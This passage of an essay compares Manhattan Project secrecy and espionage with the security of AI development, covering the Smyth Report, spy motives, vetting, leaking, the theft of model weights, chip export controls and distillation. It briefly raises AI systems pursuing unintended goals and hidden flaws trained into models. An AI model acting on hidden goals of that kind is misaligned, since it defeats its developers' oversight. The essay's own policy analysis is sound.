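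Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime science, made a more practical case to President Truman in September 1945. He proposed sharing the science but not the construction details of the bomb, which he still considered secret. He wrote that if both countries kept their science closed and spied on each other, the Soviet Union would learn a good deal from American work and the United States would learn little in return. He did not know how much Soviet spies had already learned. The government also could not keep scientific results from the Soviets without keeping them from most American scientists.

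The public was less consistent. In polls that Zaidi and Dafoe cite, about 70% of Americans that September did not want to share the secret of the bomb, but 90% thought the country could not keep it for long.

### What outsiders could work out

Secrecy can give a project away. Soviet scientists realised that the Americans must be working on a bomb when the names of well-known physicists and chemists stopped appearing in the journals. Ord dates this to 1940, which seems early, since American physicists were still publishing important results that year. He doubts that the United States could have avoided the problem, since its physicists had little time to keep publishing on harmless subjects as cover.

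The bombing of Hiroshima gave away a more important secret, that an atomic bomb was possible. Until then, any government that pursued one risked spending a fortune on something that might never work. Suppose a bomb is worth four times what it costs to develop, and a minister thinks there is a one in five chance of success. The project's expected return is only 80% of its cost, so he turns it down. Once he knows that a bomb works, the same project returns four times its cost.

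The real uncertainty was at least this large. The MAUD committee thought a plant that could make ten uranium bombs a year would cost $20 million, but the American uranium plants cost more than 40 times as much. In late 1942 Bush expected the whole American programme to cost $400 million, and it cost about $2 billion. A government that knew the true cost but not whether the bomb would work might never have started.

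After August 1945, no security system could have hidden the fact that an atomic bomb could be built, because the United States had used one publicly. AI companies are in a similar position whenever they release a model that can do something new. Their rivals learn that the effort is worth making, though not how the model works.

An announcement can have the same effect even if it gives no details. Suppose an AI company found that its unreleased model could break some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and warned the public without naming the algorithms or describing its methods. Readers would learn that the weaknesses existed and that an AI model could find them. If the company added that certain newer standards were safe, an attacker would also know not to start there. The company might still be right to speak up, since people won't replace vulnerable systems unless they know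 they need to.

### Why Groves published a book about the bomb

Within days of bombing Nagasaki, the US government released an official history of the Manhattan Project by Henry DeWolf Smyth, the head of physics at Princeton. In *The Smyth Report*, Wellerstein (2017) says he knows of no other secret weapon whose makers published a short history of it so soon after its first use. Truman approved the release himself. The British objected, and some Americans thought it would help the Soviet Union too much.

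General Groves, who was obsessive about security, supported the Smyth Report because he wanted to protect the remaining secrets. About 500,000 people had worked on the project at some point, and many would soon be going home. The report told them what they could talk about. Anything not in it was still secret, and they could go to prison for revealing it. Groves thought that without a clear line, the secrets would leak bit by bit. He also worried that uncontrolled leaks would start a quarrel among scientists that would end up in Congress.

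Bush and James Conant, the chemist who helped him run wartime research, had originally suggested the report because they thought citizens of a democracy needed some basic facts about atomic energy before they could decide what to do with it. *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report* (2012), an article on Wellerstein's blog Restricted Data, describes the odd result, a book that invited the public to discuss the bomb but threatened anyone who went even slightly too far.

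Smyth could include only material that was already known, fairly obvious or of no real use for producing bombs. He left out the critical masses of uranium and plutonium, the contamination that rules out a plutonium gun, and the implosion method with its explosive lenses and special detonators (Fourmilab, 2019). J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, disliked the draft chapters on his laboratory because they omitted so much of its real work.

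These rules also affected how people remember the project. Basic physics was easier to declassify than chemistry or engineering, and Smyth was a physicist, so he wrote mostly about physics. The historian Rebecca Press Schwartz found that later histories inherited this slant. AI writers who rely on those histories may overestimate how much the bomb depended on a few brilliant ideas, because censors had removed much of the chemistry and engineering.

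### Did the Smyth Report help Moscow?

Ord thinks the Smyth Report would have helped most countries greatly but the Soviet Union rather little, because spies had already supplied much of what was in it. In his view, it mainly confirmed intelligence that Soviet officials did not entirely trust. Gordin, whom *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* follows, thinks the report was more useful to the Soviets than that. It showed them how large the American effort had been and which methods had worked, and it served as an introduction to nuclear engineering for the many thousands of people drafted into their project.

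Gordin seems to be right, because the two kinds of information reached different people. Only a few Soviet officials and scientists could see the stolen documents, and Kurchatov had to disguise what he learned from them. The Smyth Report was public, and the Soviets quickly translated it and sold it widely. The writer Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn had it for two nights in a labour camp. He then gave a talk on it to a scientific society that prisoners had formed in their Moscow prison cell, as *Restricted Data* recounts from his *Gulag Archipelago*.

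Groves had assumed that the newspapers would soon report the broad outline of the programme anyway, and that the technical details were what needed protection. His critics answered that the outline was the valuable part, because anyone who knew which approach to take would work out the details. The Soviet Union got both, the outline from what Groves published and the details from its spies. Withholding the details would have been more effective against a country without spies.

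Secrecy might not have kept the bomb's workings hidden for long. In late 1945 a group of physicists at the University of Pennsylvania, led by William Stephens, set out to explain the bomb from published literature and basic physics. None of them had worked on it, and they hoped to prove that it had no real secret, according to Restricted Data. They submitted a book in 1946, but security concerns held it up until 1948, and officials persuaded them to drop their discussion of implosion, according to an account in Princeton Alumni Weekly by the son of one of the physicists. The group had evidently worked out something about implosion that the Smyth Report had left out, although designing a bomb that works is much harder than having the idea. The Soviet Union, the government Washington feared most, had held the full American design since 1945, so by then the censorship was keeping implosion only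 from American readers and other governments.

### The deleted sentence

The deletion of one sentence from the Smyth Report has become a standard example of how secrecy can backfire. The first edition, of about 1,000 copies, mentioned that an unexpected "poisoning" effect had almost stopped the Hanford reactors from working. Poisoning happens when fission products absorb neutrons that the chain reaction needs. Groves had considered the effect a borderline secret. Princeton University Press left the sentence out of the new edition it published in September 1945.

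In 1948 the American physicist Arnold Kramish compared the Russian translation with both versions. The translators had mainly used the Princeton edition, but they included the sentence missing from that edition, word for word. Kramish concluded that at least one Soviet expert had studied the report very closely. Ord goes further, saying that the difference between the editions alerted the Soviets to the importance of poisoning.

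This is plausible, but the translation shows only that they had the sentence. A reader of Wellerstein's blog checked other copies and found it in the 1945 British edition and a 1947 American government reprint, so the censors had failed to remove it from every edition. A translator with the British edition would have come across it without looking for deletions.

### Fifteen hundred leaks

The project's security officers spent much of their time on careless talk. The project's official history records more than 1,500 cases in which secret information reached someone who wasn't supposed to have it, along with about 100 suspected cases of espionage and 200 of sabotage. Most of the leaks seem to have been accidental, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”*. In 1943, for example, several Protestant ministers in the South preached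 sermons about the terrible energy in tiny amounts of uranium-235. Investigators traced the idea to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago.

Project workers who broke security rules usually got a reprimand and a warning about the Espionage Act. The official history says security rested mainly on patriotism and loyalty to the soldiers. Relying on these loyalties worked well enough with people who might talk carelessly, but it was little use against spies who believed they were doing the right thing.

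The figure of 1,500 cases is hard to interpret because it includes only those that investigators heard about. Among 500,000 people, it comes to about one case for every 330, which is a low rate, but investigators did not solve the most damaging leaks during the war. An AI company that counts its known leaks would have the same difficulty.

### How secrecy misled the government

Zaidi and Dafoe think the worst effects of atomic secrecy were on the American government. Groves controlled who knew what, so he could win an argument by telling his opponents that they didn't have the facts. This helped him defend his belief in a long American monopoly. Bush, Conant and Szilard all expected the Soviets to get a bomb much sooner, but secrecy rules kept them from making their case in 1944 and early 1945. Truman accepted Groves's view, and so did much of the public, who assumed that the man with the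 most secrets would forecast best.

The armed forces were poorly informed too. In January 1946 military planners chose 17 Soviet cities as targets and assumed they would have 196 atomic bombs, half of them in reserve. At the end of that year the United States had about seven. None of the air bases in the plan had the pits needed to load the bombs into aircraft. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officers, complained that Groves was keeping intelligence from them.

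Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that governments should think carefully before making more information secret, and should bring in technical experts and people with a wide range of views. They concede that secrecy can sometimes help. For example, President Nixon's approach to China might have failed if he had begun it in public, because hawkish voters could have punished him.

This is the most convincing of the historical arguments against secrecy, because secrecy did this harm whether or not the secrets leaked. If Groves had kept out every Soviet spy, American planners would still have been preparing to use bombs that did not exist. If a government closed off an AI project in the same way, its leaders could easily not know what the project's systems could do.

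### How open should AI developers be?

Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), argues that whether openness is good depends on what developers share. In the short term, he expects publishing code and research to do mostly good, since more people can use the technology at little extra cost. Secrecy also makes hiring harder, because talented young researchers want to publish to show other employers what they can do.

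Bostrom worries about what openness would do later, when developers are close to building very advanced AI. If they shared their code, their scientific ideas and perhaps the abilities of their systems, the race between them would be closer, and a developer that slowed down for safety or limited what its system could do might lose. Openness would also make it less likely that a small group kept the benefits of AI for itself. He thinks it is probably good in any case for developers to be open about their safety methods and goals, and he favours letting outsiders help with safety work and review a project's plans.

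*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* raises the concern that it will be hard to keep AI secret and still make it safe. Developers don't fully understand how their systems work, and the main danger may be that a system pursues goals its makers never intended and haven't noticed. Secrecy would leave fewer people able to notice those goals. The essay suggests that something like this happened early in the Cold War, when the United States built a huge thermonuclear arsenal without seriously studying how catastrophic a thermonuclear war would be.

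This is also a problem for Bostrom's compromise. A company can publish a safety method without giving away its best model, but outsiders often need access to the model to test whether the method works on it. The company could let a few trusted researchers examine the model on its own computers. That would be better than nothing, but each researcher would be another person who might leak.

### Can a secret project check its own work?

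Wartime secrecy prevented anyone outside the Manhattan Project from checking the calculations showing that an atomic explosion would not set fire to the atmosphere. Ord adds that the physicists who did the calculations had a motive to find the test safe, since their country wanted the bomb, and that a few scientists from one country were deciding for everyone on Earth.

The wartime group was right about the atmosphere, but American weapons scientists later made a serious mistake about a similar question. In 1954 they expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to release the energy of 5 million tons of TNT. It released three times as much, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute. They had spent longer on the calculation and knew more about the physics than the wartime group. The error shows that a group of excellent scientists can be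 confident and wrong, though outside reviewers might not have caught it.

Some early LessWrong readers argued that a secret AI project would suffer because nobody outside could review its work. Someone offered the Manhattan Project as a counterexample, but another reader called it a very misleading one. The project employed a large share of the best physicists in the Western world, who discussed their work freely with each other, so it had less need of outsiders. No AI project at the time was anywhere near that size. The same reader pointed out that the Manhattan Project had not kept its secrets very well either, and thought that only a handful of people could keep secrets reliably.

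If that is right, a small project can keep its secrets but may miss its own mistakes, and if it grows large enough to check its own work, it will leak. The leading AI companies are now far bigger than the institute those readers had in mind, so the case for their reviewing their own work is stronger than it was. But size does not solve the problem Ord raised, because thousands of employees who want a product to succeed may all overlook the same risk, which an outsider is more likely to ask about.

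### When secrecy outlasts its purpose

The scientists who began censoring themselves in 1939 expected to stop when the danger had passed. Wellerstein told Grace that their informal promises gave way to reviews by physics journals, then to rules administered by civilian officials, and by 1943 to military secrecy. Even the military planners expected most of it to end soon after the war, but it became permanent.

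*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* quotes a later book in which Wellerstein warns scientists in other fields that "once the controls come in, they don't go away fast", and that they may not stop a technology from spreading. The essay applies this warning to AI, arguing that if secrecy is hard to undo, safety concerns may never reach everyone who needs to hear them. It leaves open whether this is enough to justify a presumption against secrecy.

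Wellerstein thinks information may be worth hiding if nobody else is likely to discover it independently, if it would do much more harm than good, and if its holders can control it. Few atomic secrets met all three conditions. Several physicists thought of the chain reaction as soon as they heard about fission, German scientists worked out the plutonium route for themselves, and Los Alamos could not control its bomb design.

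In AI, the weights of a powerful model are probably the best candidate for secrecy. A rival can train its own model but can't rediscover someone else's weights, and the owner can keep them on a few guarded computers. Hiding algorithmic insights for long is harder to justify, because other researchers may well have the same idea. The case for secrecy is weakest for most discoveries about how to make AI safe, since they have few harmful uses and do the most good if every developer knows about them.

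## What would lead an insider to spy on an AI project?

A company that guards its model weights still has to let some employees work with them. The Manhattan Project had the same problem. Its most damaging spies were trusted staff, and much of what they handed over was their own work or papers they were allowed to read.

### Two physicists and their reasons

Klaus Fuchs was the son of a German pastor who taught him to follow his conscience. At university he left the Social Democrats for the Communists because he thought the Social Democrats had failed to oppose Hitler effectively. When he learned what his war work in Britain was for, he contacted the Soviets himself. In the part of his 1950 confession that prosecutors read in court, reprinted by the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, he said that at the time he had complete confidence in Soviet policy and believed the Western Allies were deliberately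 letting Germany and the Soviet Union fight each other to death.

Fuchs also explained that he had deceived his friends by dividing his mind into two compartments. In one he was relaxed and happy with his colleagues, and he relied on the other to step in if he came close to giving himself away. Looking back, he called this a "controlled schizophrenia". Hans Bethe, his superior at Los Alamos, said that if Fuchs was a spy, "he played his role absolutely perfectly".

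In another passage, in the National Archives' *Klaus Fuchs confesses*, Fuchs said he had at first meant only to tell Moscow that work on a bomb was going on. The Soviets asked for details, and he agreed to supply them. Later, at Harwell, he began to have doubts and held some information back.

Fuchs may have exaggerated his doubts, but his reason for starting to spy is the same either way. He confessed while he still hoped to keep his job, and after his release from prison he told KGB officers that bourgeois ideology had influenced him too much but that he had since corrected himself.

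Theodore Hall was also a communist, but he talked mainly about the balance of power. According to the KGB's notes from 1944, he said the Soviet Union was the only country that could be trusted with such a terrible weapon. Since nobody could take it away from other countries, he said, Moscow should keep up with the work so that it couldn't be blackmailed at a peace conference. More than fifty years later, Hall wrote in a statement quoted in the Associated Press' *Suspected Spy Tells Story After 50 Years* that he had worried about an American atomic monopoly if a depression followed the war.

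Hall's later version leaves out his trust in Moscow. He had a reason to play it down by then, and his Soviet contact in 1944 had a reason to make a new recruit sound loyal. Both versions include his fear of what the United States might do with an atomic monopoly, so that is probably the most reliable part.

### Token payments and helpful relatives

Money mattered very little to most of the spies. The Joint Committee found that Fuchs accepted small sums for expenses, that Alan Nunn May's Soviet contacts made him take $500, and that David Greenglass willingly took $850. The committee thought money might have been a real inducement only for Greenglass. Ord notes that spies were often disgusted when Soviet officers offered to pay them for their time.

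The officers kept offering because a payment tied the spy to them. Someone who has passed a few papers to an ally can tell himself he was only sharing science, but this is much harder once he has taken cash. The payment also gave the Soviets something to blackmail him with. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* adds that payment increased the punishment a spy could expect, which made him less likely to confess. Fuchs knew about the practice and told his courier that he had accepted money to prove his loyalty.

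Relatives made spying easier too. Fuchs's sister helped him make contact with his courier several times, and Greenglass's wife and brother-in-law recruited him. The essay suggests that family loyalty may also have stopped spies from giving up. But Greenglass testified against his sister Ethel and her husband, Julius Rosenberg, and both were executed.

It was also easier to spy for an ally than for an enemy. The United States sent the Soviet Union Lend-Lease shipments and granted its official request for a kilogram of uranium, though it deliberately sent impure metal. The Joint Committee found signs that Nunn May had justified his spying partly on the grounds that an ally deserved help.

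### Why security failed

The Army ran the project's security itself. The FBI, which was on bad terms with Army intelligence, had no responsibility for checking atomic workers until 1947. General Groves also worried that Congress would discover the project's enormous budget and cut it off, or investigate him after the war. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, drawing on Wellerstein's work, suggests that keeping politicians uninformed took energy away from catching Soviet spies. Groves later told Congress that his security system had been meant mainly to prevent leaks and indiscretions, rather than to find disloyal staff.

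The Joint Committee gave a more sympathetic explanation. The project's existence was itself a secret from Germany and Japan, so security officers had to watch everyone who worked on it and could not concentrate on the few hundred people who knew enough to help the Soviet Union greatly.

Both explanations are plausible, but neither accounts for Fuchs. He came with the British delegation, and the Americans accepted Britain's assurance that he was loyal without asking what it was based on. British officials had known since 1941 that the Gestapo had listed him as a communist, but they had no way to check this, and they presumably found it easy to discount what the Gestapo said about a refugee from the Nazis. Better relations between the FBI and the Army would not have helped. An AI company that gives partners or contractors access to its systems may likewise be relying on someone else's checks.

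A thorough check might have kept Fuchs out, but the project would have lost a man whom Bethe called one of the most valuable in his division. Many of the world's best scientists sympathised with the Soviet Union, but very few of them became spies. Suppose 300 people knew the most important secrets, 30 of them were communist sympathisers, and 3 of those 30 were spies. A rule against sympathisers would have removed all 3 spies, along with 27 loyal scientists whom the project urgently needed.

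Watching how people behaved would not have worked much better, because Fuchs had a reputation for following security rules scrupulously.

### What might motivate an AI spy

No government today has an ideology with the worldwide following that communism had among educated people in the 1940s, so *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* looks for other motives. It considers nationalism the obvious one, because it is still common and can lead people to help companies in their home country as well as its government. A. Q. Khan, the most important nuclear spy outside the Manhattan Project, acted out of Pakistani nationalism. A government might also force its citizens abroad to help.

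According to the essay, money is likely to motivate AI spies more than it did atomic spies in the 1940s. Those spies risked decades in prison or death, which made the work unattractive to anyone who only wanted to get rich. Most leading AI research takes place in private companies, where people are used to working for money and the penalties for stealing secrets are lighter. These companies also lack anything like the government's security clearance system.

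The third motive in the essay is a belief in open-source software, whose supporters oppose secrecy in programming. Ord makes a similar suggestion about openness, and Nunn May is a small precedent for it. He seems to have told himself that giving secrets to the Soviets was in the tradition of scientists freely exchanging ideas.

A communist had a reason to give secrets to one particular government and do it secretly, but someone who believes that everyone should have a technology has no reason to prefer one recipient and would be more likely to post it online. That could do more damage, since every rival would get it. However, the company would know straight away what it had lost, whereas the United States did not find out about Fuchs for years.

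The essay describes Hall's fear of a monopoly but does not include it among the likely motives for AI spies. That fear does not depend on any particular ideology and could easily recur. An employee who believes that his company's system will give one country or company overwhelming power may decide, as Hall did, that a rival should have the technology too.

### The engineer who copied Google's files

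The recent case of Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer who joined Google in 2019, is a modest test of these predictions. Between May 2022 and April 2023, he copied more than two thousand pages of confidential information about Google's AI technology to a personal account, according to trial evidence described in China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). While still at Google, he negotiated to become chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up and then founded his own company. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

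In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets, as the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* reports. In August the trial judge threw out the espionage convictions for lack of evidence that Ding knew of or intended a benefit to the Chinese government, according to ChinaTechNews' *Federal Judge Reverses Ex-Google Engineer's Conviction in AI Trade Secrets Case* (2026). Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* describes the evidence as showing an "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" theft. The judge upheld the trade-secret convictions, which Ding is appealing.

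The case fits the essay's prediction about money fairly well, since Ding stood to gain from his own company. The evidence for nationalism is weaker. He stressed China's AI policies to investors, and in his application to a Shanghai government talent programme he said he planned to help China obtain internationally competitive computing power. He may have meant it, but an entrepreneur who wanted funding from either would have said much the same.

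One case can't show which motive is most common, and court records cover only the people prosecutors decide to charge. Hall would not appear in them, although the FBI questioned him in 1951, according to the Nuclear Museum.

### Leaking as a brake on dangerous projects

Some people on LessWrong hoped that insiders would break secrecy. The post *Snowdenizing UFAI* proposes that AI researchers pledge to fight unsafe projects, if necessary by revealing the risks to the public. Its title refers to Edward Snowden, who revealed secret American surveillance programmes, and to "unfriendly AI", an old term for AI whose goals conflict with human welfare.

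The post is less about leaks than about the fear of them. If managers suspected that any talented researcher might talk, they would impose clumsy rules and reject good candidates, which would slow down a dangerous project. After Snowden, for example, American intelligence agencies began requiring two people to be present when anyone opened sensitive files.

Several readers thought the pledge would backfire because employers could use it to decide whom not to hire, leaving a secret government project with fewer people who cared about safety. The author answered that if only a handful of researchers could build such a system, excluding them would delay it. That was reasonable when the field was tiny, but it is a much weaker answer now that large companies employ thousands of people. Another reader pointed out that leakers would also be a problem for careful projects.

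One reader doubted that managers had much to fear. About 5 million Americans held high security clearances, and the reader guessed that there had been only 10 or 20 leaks driven by ethics in two decades, or at most one a year. At that rate, an organisation with 5,000 employees would average one such leak every thousand years.

Four known Soviet spies worked at Los Alamos between 1944 and 1946, among a few thousand staff. The two figures measure different things, but they suggest that an average across millions of people is a poor guide to one laboratory. Most people with clearances never see anything that troubles their conscience, while many AI researchers have strong views about what they are building. The count of leaks also leaves out anyone who quietly gave secrets to a foreign government.

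### What vetting would cost

Another reader of the post argued that the United States should have chosen its atomic scientists more carefully, even if that delayed the bomb by several years. This has some appeal in hindsight, but the project's leaders thought they were racing Germany, and such a delay would have seemed far more dangerous to them than a leak to an ally.

Screening by nationality would have worked badly in the 1940s, though it might seem an easier option, especially after a case like Ding's. Hall and Greenglass were born in the United States and Nunn May in Britain. A rule against foreign-born scientists would have excluded Fuchs, but also Bethe, Fermi, Szilard and Teller.

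The best-known warning about this kind of suspicion is the case of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born aerospace engineer whom the United States deported during the Cold War over unproven allegations that he was a spy. He went on to build missile systems for China. By deporting him, the American government gave China his skill and judgement as well as the knowledge a spy could have copied from his papers.

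*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* uses his case to argue that restricting people because of their supposed national loyalties can be ineffective as well as unjust. It also warns that background checks could put careful AI projects at a disadvantage, because less careful competitors would hire the people those projects rejected. Checks therefore make the most sense for the few employees who can copy a model's weights, provided they consider conduct and connections rather than ethnicity. Limiting how much any one employee can copy would also help, and wouldn't require guessing who is loyal.

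### Telling a regulator or telling a rival

An insider who warns the public or a regulator about a dangerous system does something quite different from what Fuchs did. He needs to show that the danger exists, which seldom requires revealing how to build the system, whereas a spy's information is valuable to a rival because it helps the rival build one. Going public can still help rivals by accident, and one reader of *Snowdenizing UFAI* worried that governments would respond to a leak by speeding up their projects and hiding them better. A regulator, by contrast, could investigate without telling anyone else.

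The atomic scientists had few legitimate ways to raise political concerns. After Roosevelt gave nuclear policy to a small committee, Vannevar Bush told the scientists not to discuss it or suggest ideas. Ord considers this a serious mistake, because much of the best thinking about the bomb came from scientists.

A better way to raise concerns would probably not have stopped Fuchs, who went to the Soviets as soon as he knew what he was working on. It might have made a difference to Hall, though at nineteen he could hardly have expected to change American policy. It would be most useful to AI employees who are worried about safety and don't want to help a rival. Fuchs's confession suggests that without it, they could end up revealing more than they intended. He meant to tell Moscow only that the bomb project existed, but his contacts wanted details of the bomb itself.

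## Where does the comparison fit AI poorly?

After Fuchs gave the Soviet Union the details of the bomb, it still needed uranium, reactors, chemical plants and thousands of workers, and getting them took four more years. Someone who copies the weights of an AI model has the finished product and needs only suitable computers to run it. This is the biggest difference between the two cases, and it makes theft look more dangerous for AI than it was for the bomb. Several smaller differences make it look less dangerous.

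### Recipes and finished products

A spy in an AI project could steal algorithmic insights or model weights, which are very different. An algorithmic insight, such as a better way to train a model, is a recipe, like the implosion design, and the thief still has to gather data, write software and pay for a training run. The weights are the product of that training run.

| What the thief takes | What he must still supply | Delay before he can use it | Can he improve on it? |
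|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb design | Fissile material, factories, explosives | About 50 months for the Soviet Union | Yes, once his scientists understand it |
| Algorithmic insight | Data, engineers, enough compute to train a model | Probably months | Yes, by combining it with his own methods |
| Model weights | Enough compute to run the model | Probably days or weeks | Partly: he can train the model further, but he lacks the recipe for its successor |

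The Soviet delay runs from June 1945, when Harry Gold delivered the bomb design, to the first Soviet test in August 1949. The other two delays are rough guesses for a thief who already has engineers and a data centre.

Weights are also quick to copy. The files can run to terabytes, but Tschirhart and Stockton (2025) point out in *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* that copying them is trivial for anyone with unrestricted access. A terabyte takes a little over two hours to send at a gigabit per second. If the owner limits outgoing traffic to a megabit per second, it takes three months, which gives security staff a reasonable chance of noticing.

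Limits on copying data out of a lab do little to protect ideas. Fuchs wrote out equations from memory, and an AI researcher could take an insight to a rival in the same way. But nobody can memorise the hundreds of billions of numbers that make up a large model's weights, so weights are easier to guard than ideas, even though losing them is worse.

A thief can test stolen model weights the same day, so one spy might be enough, whereas the Soviets needed several to vouch for the bomb design. The thief would find it harder to rule out a hidden flaw that the owner had trained into the model.

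The main problem for someone who steals an AI model is that the copy soon goes out of date if they cannot improve it, and they can run the model without learning much about how to train the next one. Soviet physicists, by contrast, had to understand the American bomb design to build it, and by 1951 they had tested a lighter and more powerful bomb of their own.

That matters less if the stolen model can do some of the research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Code is a poor measure of progress, but Cotra (2026) offers more direct evidence in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluding from an outside assessment that Anthropic had probably crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". The threshold requires AI to have plausibly doubled the pace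 of progress relative to the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much.

An AI model that speeds up its developer's research might do much the same for a thief with similar staff and compute. Soviet physicists could have taken a stolen bomb apart to study it, but they could not have used it to do their research.

### Does spying matter less if scaling works?

In 2021, *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* predicted that spying would matter less if the scaling hypothesis was true. The hypothesis is that existing methods can produce transformative AI, given enough compute and data. If so, AI developers aren't missing any idea comparable to implosion, and a spy who brings them abstract ideas about algorithms will make little difference.

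The essay allowed that spies might still pass on engineering detail and useful ideas about data or about assembling enough compute. Even Gwern Branwen, a prominent advocate of the hypothesis, warned against underestimating "the amount of tweaking and special sauce" that copying a large model takes.

But the published short version of the essay does not cover the theft of a trained model, and the prediction is backwards for that kind of theft. If progress depends mainly on larger training runs, each new model costs more to train, and a thief who copies the weights avoids the whole cost.

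The prediction is doubtful even for ideas. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in AI capabilities in recent years. His statement doesn't refute the scaling hypothesis, since developers might have got the same results from older methods at far greater expense, but it does suggest that there are plenty of ideas worth stealing.

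The essay wrongly treated scale and ideas as alternatives. The more developers rely on scale, the more a secret method for saving compute is worth to a rival. If a method lets a developer train an equally good model with a quarter of the compute, it saves $7.5 million on a $10 million training run and $750 million on a $1 billion run.

Anthropic evidently thinks its methods are worth protecting. It gave METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, extensive access for the assessment that Cotra discussed. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. Its stated aim was to take out "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

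We don't know what is in the removed passages, but an experiment with public methods gives some idea of what a spy should look for. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took a public recipe for building models and a public collection of training data from each year between 2019 and 2025. They trained small models on different combinations and compared them on fairly easy tests. Over the period, better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient.

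The experiment used models that were tiny by commercial standards, and it covered only the first stage of training. If the same is true of large models, though, the best secrets are about how a company collects and filters its data, which was one of the essay's exceptions. AI espionage would then be more like stealing drawings of the Oak Ridge plant than stealing the implosion design. But the Soviets had to build machinery from their drawings, whereas a program that filters data works as soon as someone copies it.

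A spy would probably need to take a lot of this material. Ten separate improvements that each raise training efficiency by 25% together make training about nine times as efficient, but a spy who takes only one of them gains 25%.

The essay's strongest point is that a spy can't photograph tacit knowledge, the skill and judgement that people can't easily write down. Its example is research taste, the ability to tell which problems are worth working on. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy described how doctoral students acquire it partly by watching their adviser's face when they propose a project. A spy could try to win researchers over to his side, but the Soviets found it hard to trust spies who had moved to the Soviet Union, such as George Koval and Oscar Seborer.

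The protection this gives a leader depends on how much better its researchers' taste is than its nearest rivals', a question the essay left open. Several companies now have models of nearly equal ability, so the difference in taste is probably small. A company can also hire a rival's researchers openly, which Stalin could not do. Tacit knowledge is likely to be a bigger obstacle for a country whose researchers are well behind.

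### Are chips the new uranium?

The United States tried to keep uranium from the Soviet Union, and it now tries to keep advanced AI chips from China. In November 2026 it extended its chip controls to computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. The Commerce Department bureau that runs the controls said this was to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the existing restrictions (BIS 2026).

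The Soviet Union needed uranium in its own reactors, but a company can train a model remotely, on chips in a country where it has no staff. Export controls on chips therefore have a loophole that controls on uranium did not.

According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the new control requires an exporter to get a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China or certain other countries. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, with linked data centres counted as one. Total processing performance is a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in each calculation.

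Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, scores about 15,800 on this measure, so the threshold is roughly 760 of them. We can work out what a Chinese company could do with that many:

- To train a model with 10²⁶ operations, it would need about ten and a half years, if the chips ran at 40% of their top speed.
- To train a model with 10²⁵ operations, it would need about a year.
- To run a stolen model whose weights take up one terabyte, it would need about 16 chips, so it could run 47 copies at once.

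The control therefore seriously hinders a thief who has stolen an idea and needs to train a large model, but it barely hinders one who has stolen weights and only wants to run them. The uranium controls had no such gap, because a country with a complete bomb design still needed as much fissile material as the country that invented the bomb.

Running 47 copies of a model is still very different from running millions. A thief who wanted to automate AI research or supply a whole economy would need far more chips, and Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A thief short of chips could still have the model, but the shortage would limit what he could do with it.

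A shortage of computing power may also make some stolen ideas less useful. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help only in large training runs. In his example, with invented numbers, a method makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁰ operations and four times as efficient in a run of 10²⁵. A rival that had only enough computing power for the smaller run would gain little by stealing the method.

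The amount of compute needed for a given AI ability keeps falling. By Patel and Han's figures, better data and better training recipes together made small training runs about 44 times as efficient in six years. Bomb designers also learned to use less fissile material, but their gains were far smaller. A limit on chips that works today may not prevent someone from training a dangerous model in a few years.

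It may already be too loose. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. In a LessWrong comment, backslashN (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026) called this bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute. One such proposal, Plan A, would let developers publish their algorithms, on the assumption that monitors could watch every group of computers large enough to use them. If strong models need less compute than people thought, monitors would have to watch smaller groups of computers too. Another user replied that the figure covered most of the year's models but not necessarily the most powerful. This is a fair correction, but methods that work for the largest models usually need less compute later.

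The same November rule formally abolished a separate export category for model weights, which the Biden administration had created in January 2025. This changed little in practice, because the Trump administration had already said it would not enforce the category, and stealing weights is illegal anyway. But American export policy now relies almost entirely on chip controls, and these work least well against someone who already has the weights.

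### Copying a model by asking it questions

A rival can use distillation to copy some of a model's abilities without a spy or a break-in. The rival sends the model many questions, records the answers, and trains its own model to give similar ones. The rival needs some compute and a reasonably good starting model, but not the original's weights or training data. The answers may also be cheap. If a company charged $10 per million words, a billion words of answers would cost $10,000.

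Tschirhart and Stockton describe distillation as partly reconstructing a model's weights. Strictly, distillation reproduces the model's behaviour, and the new model's weights may be completely different. They also mention that researchers extracted part of an OpenAI model's weights just by sending it queries.

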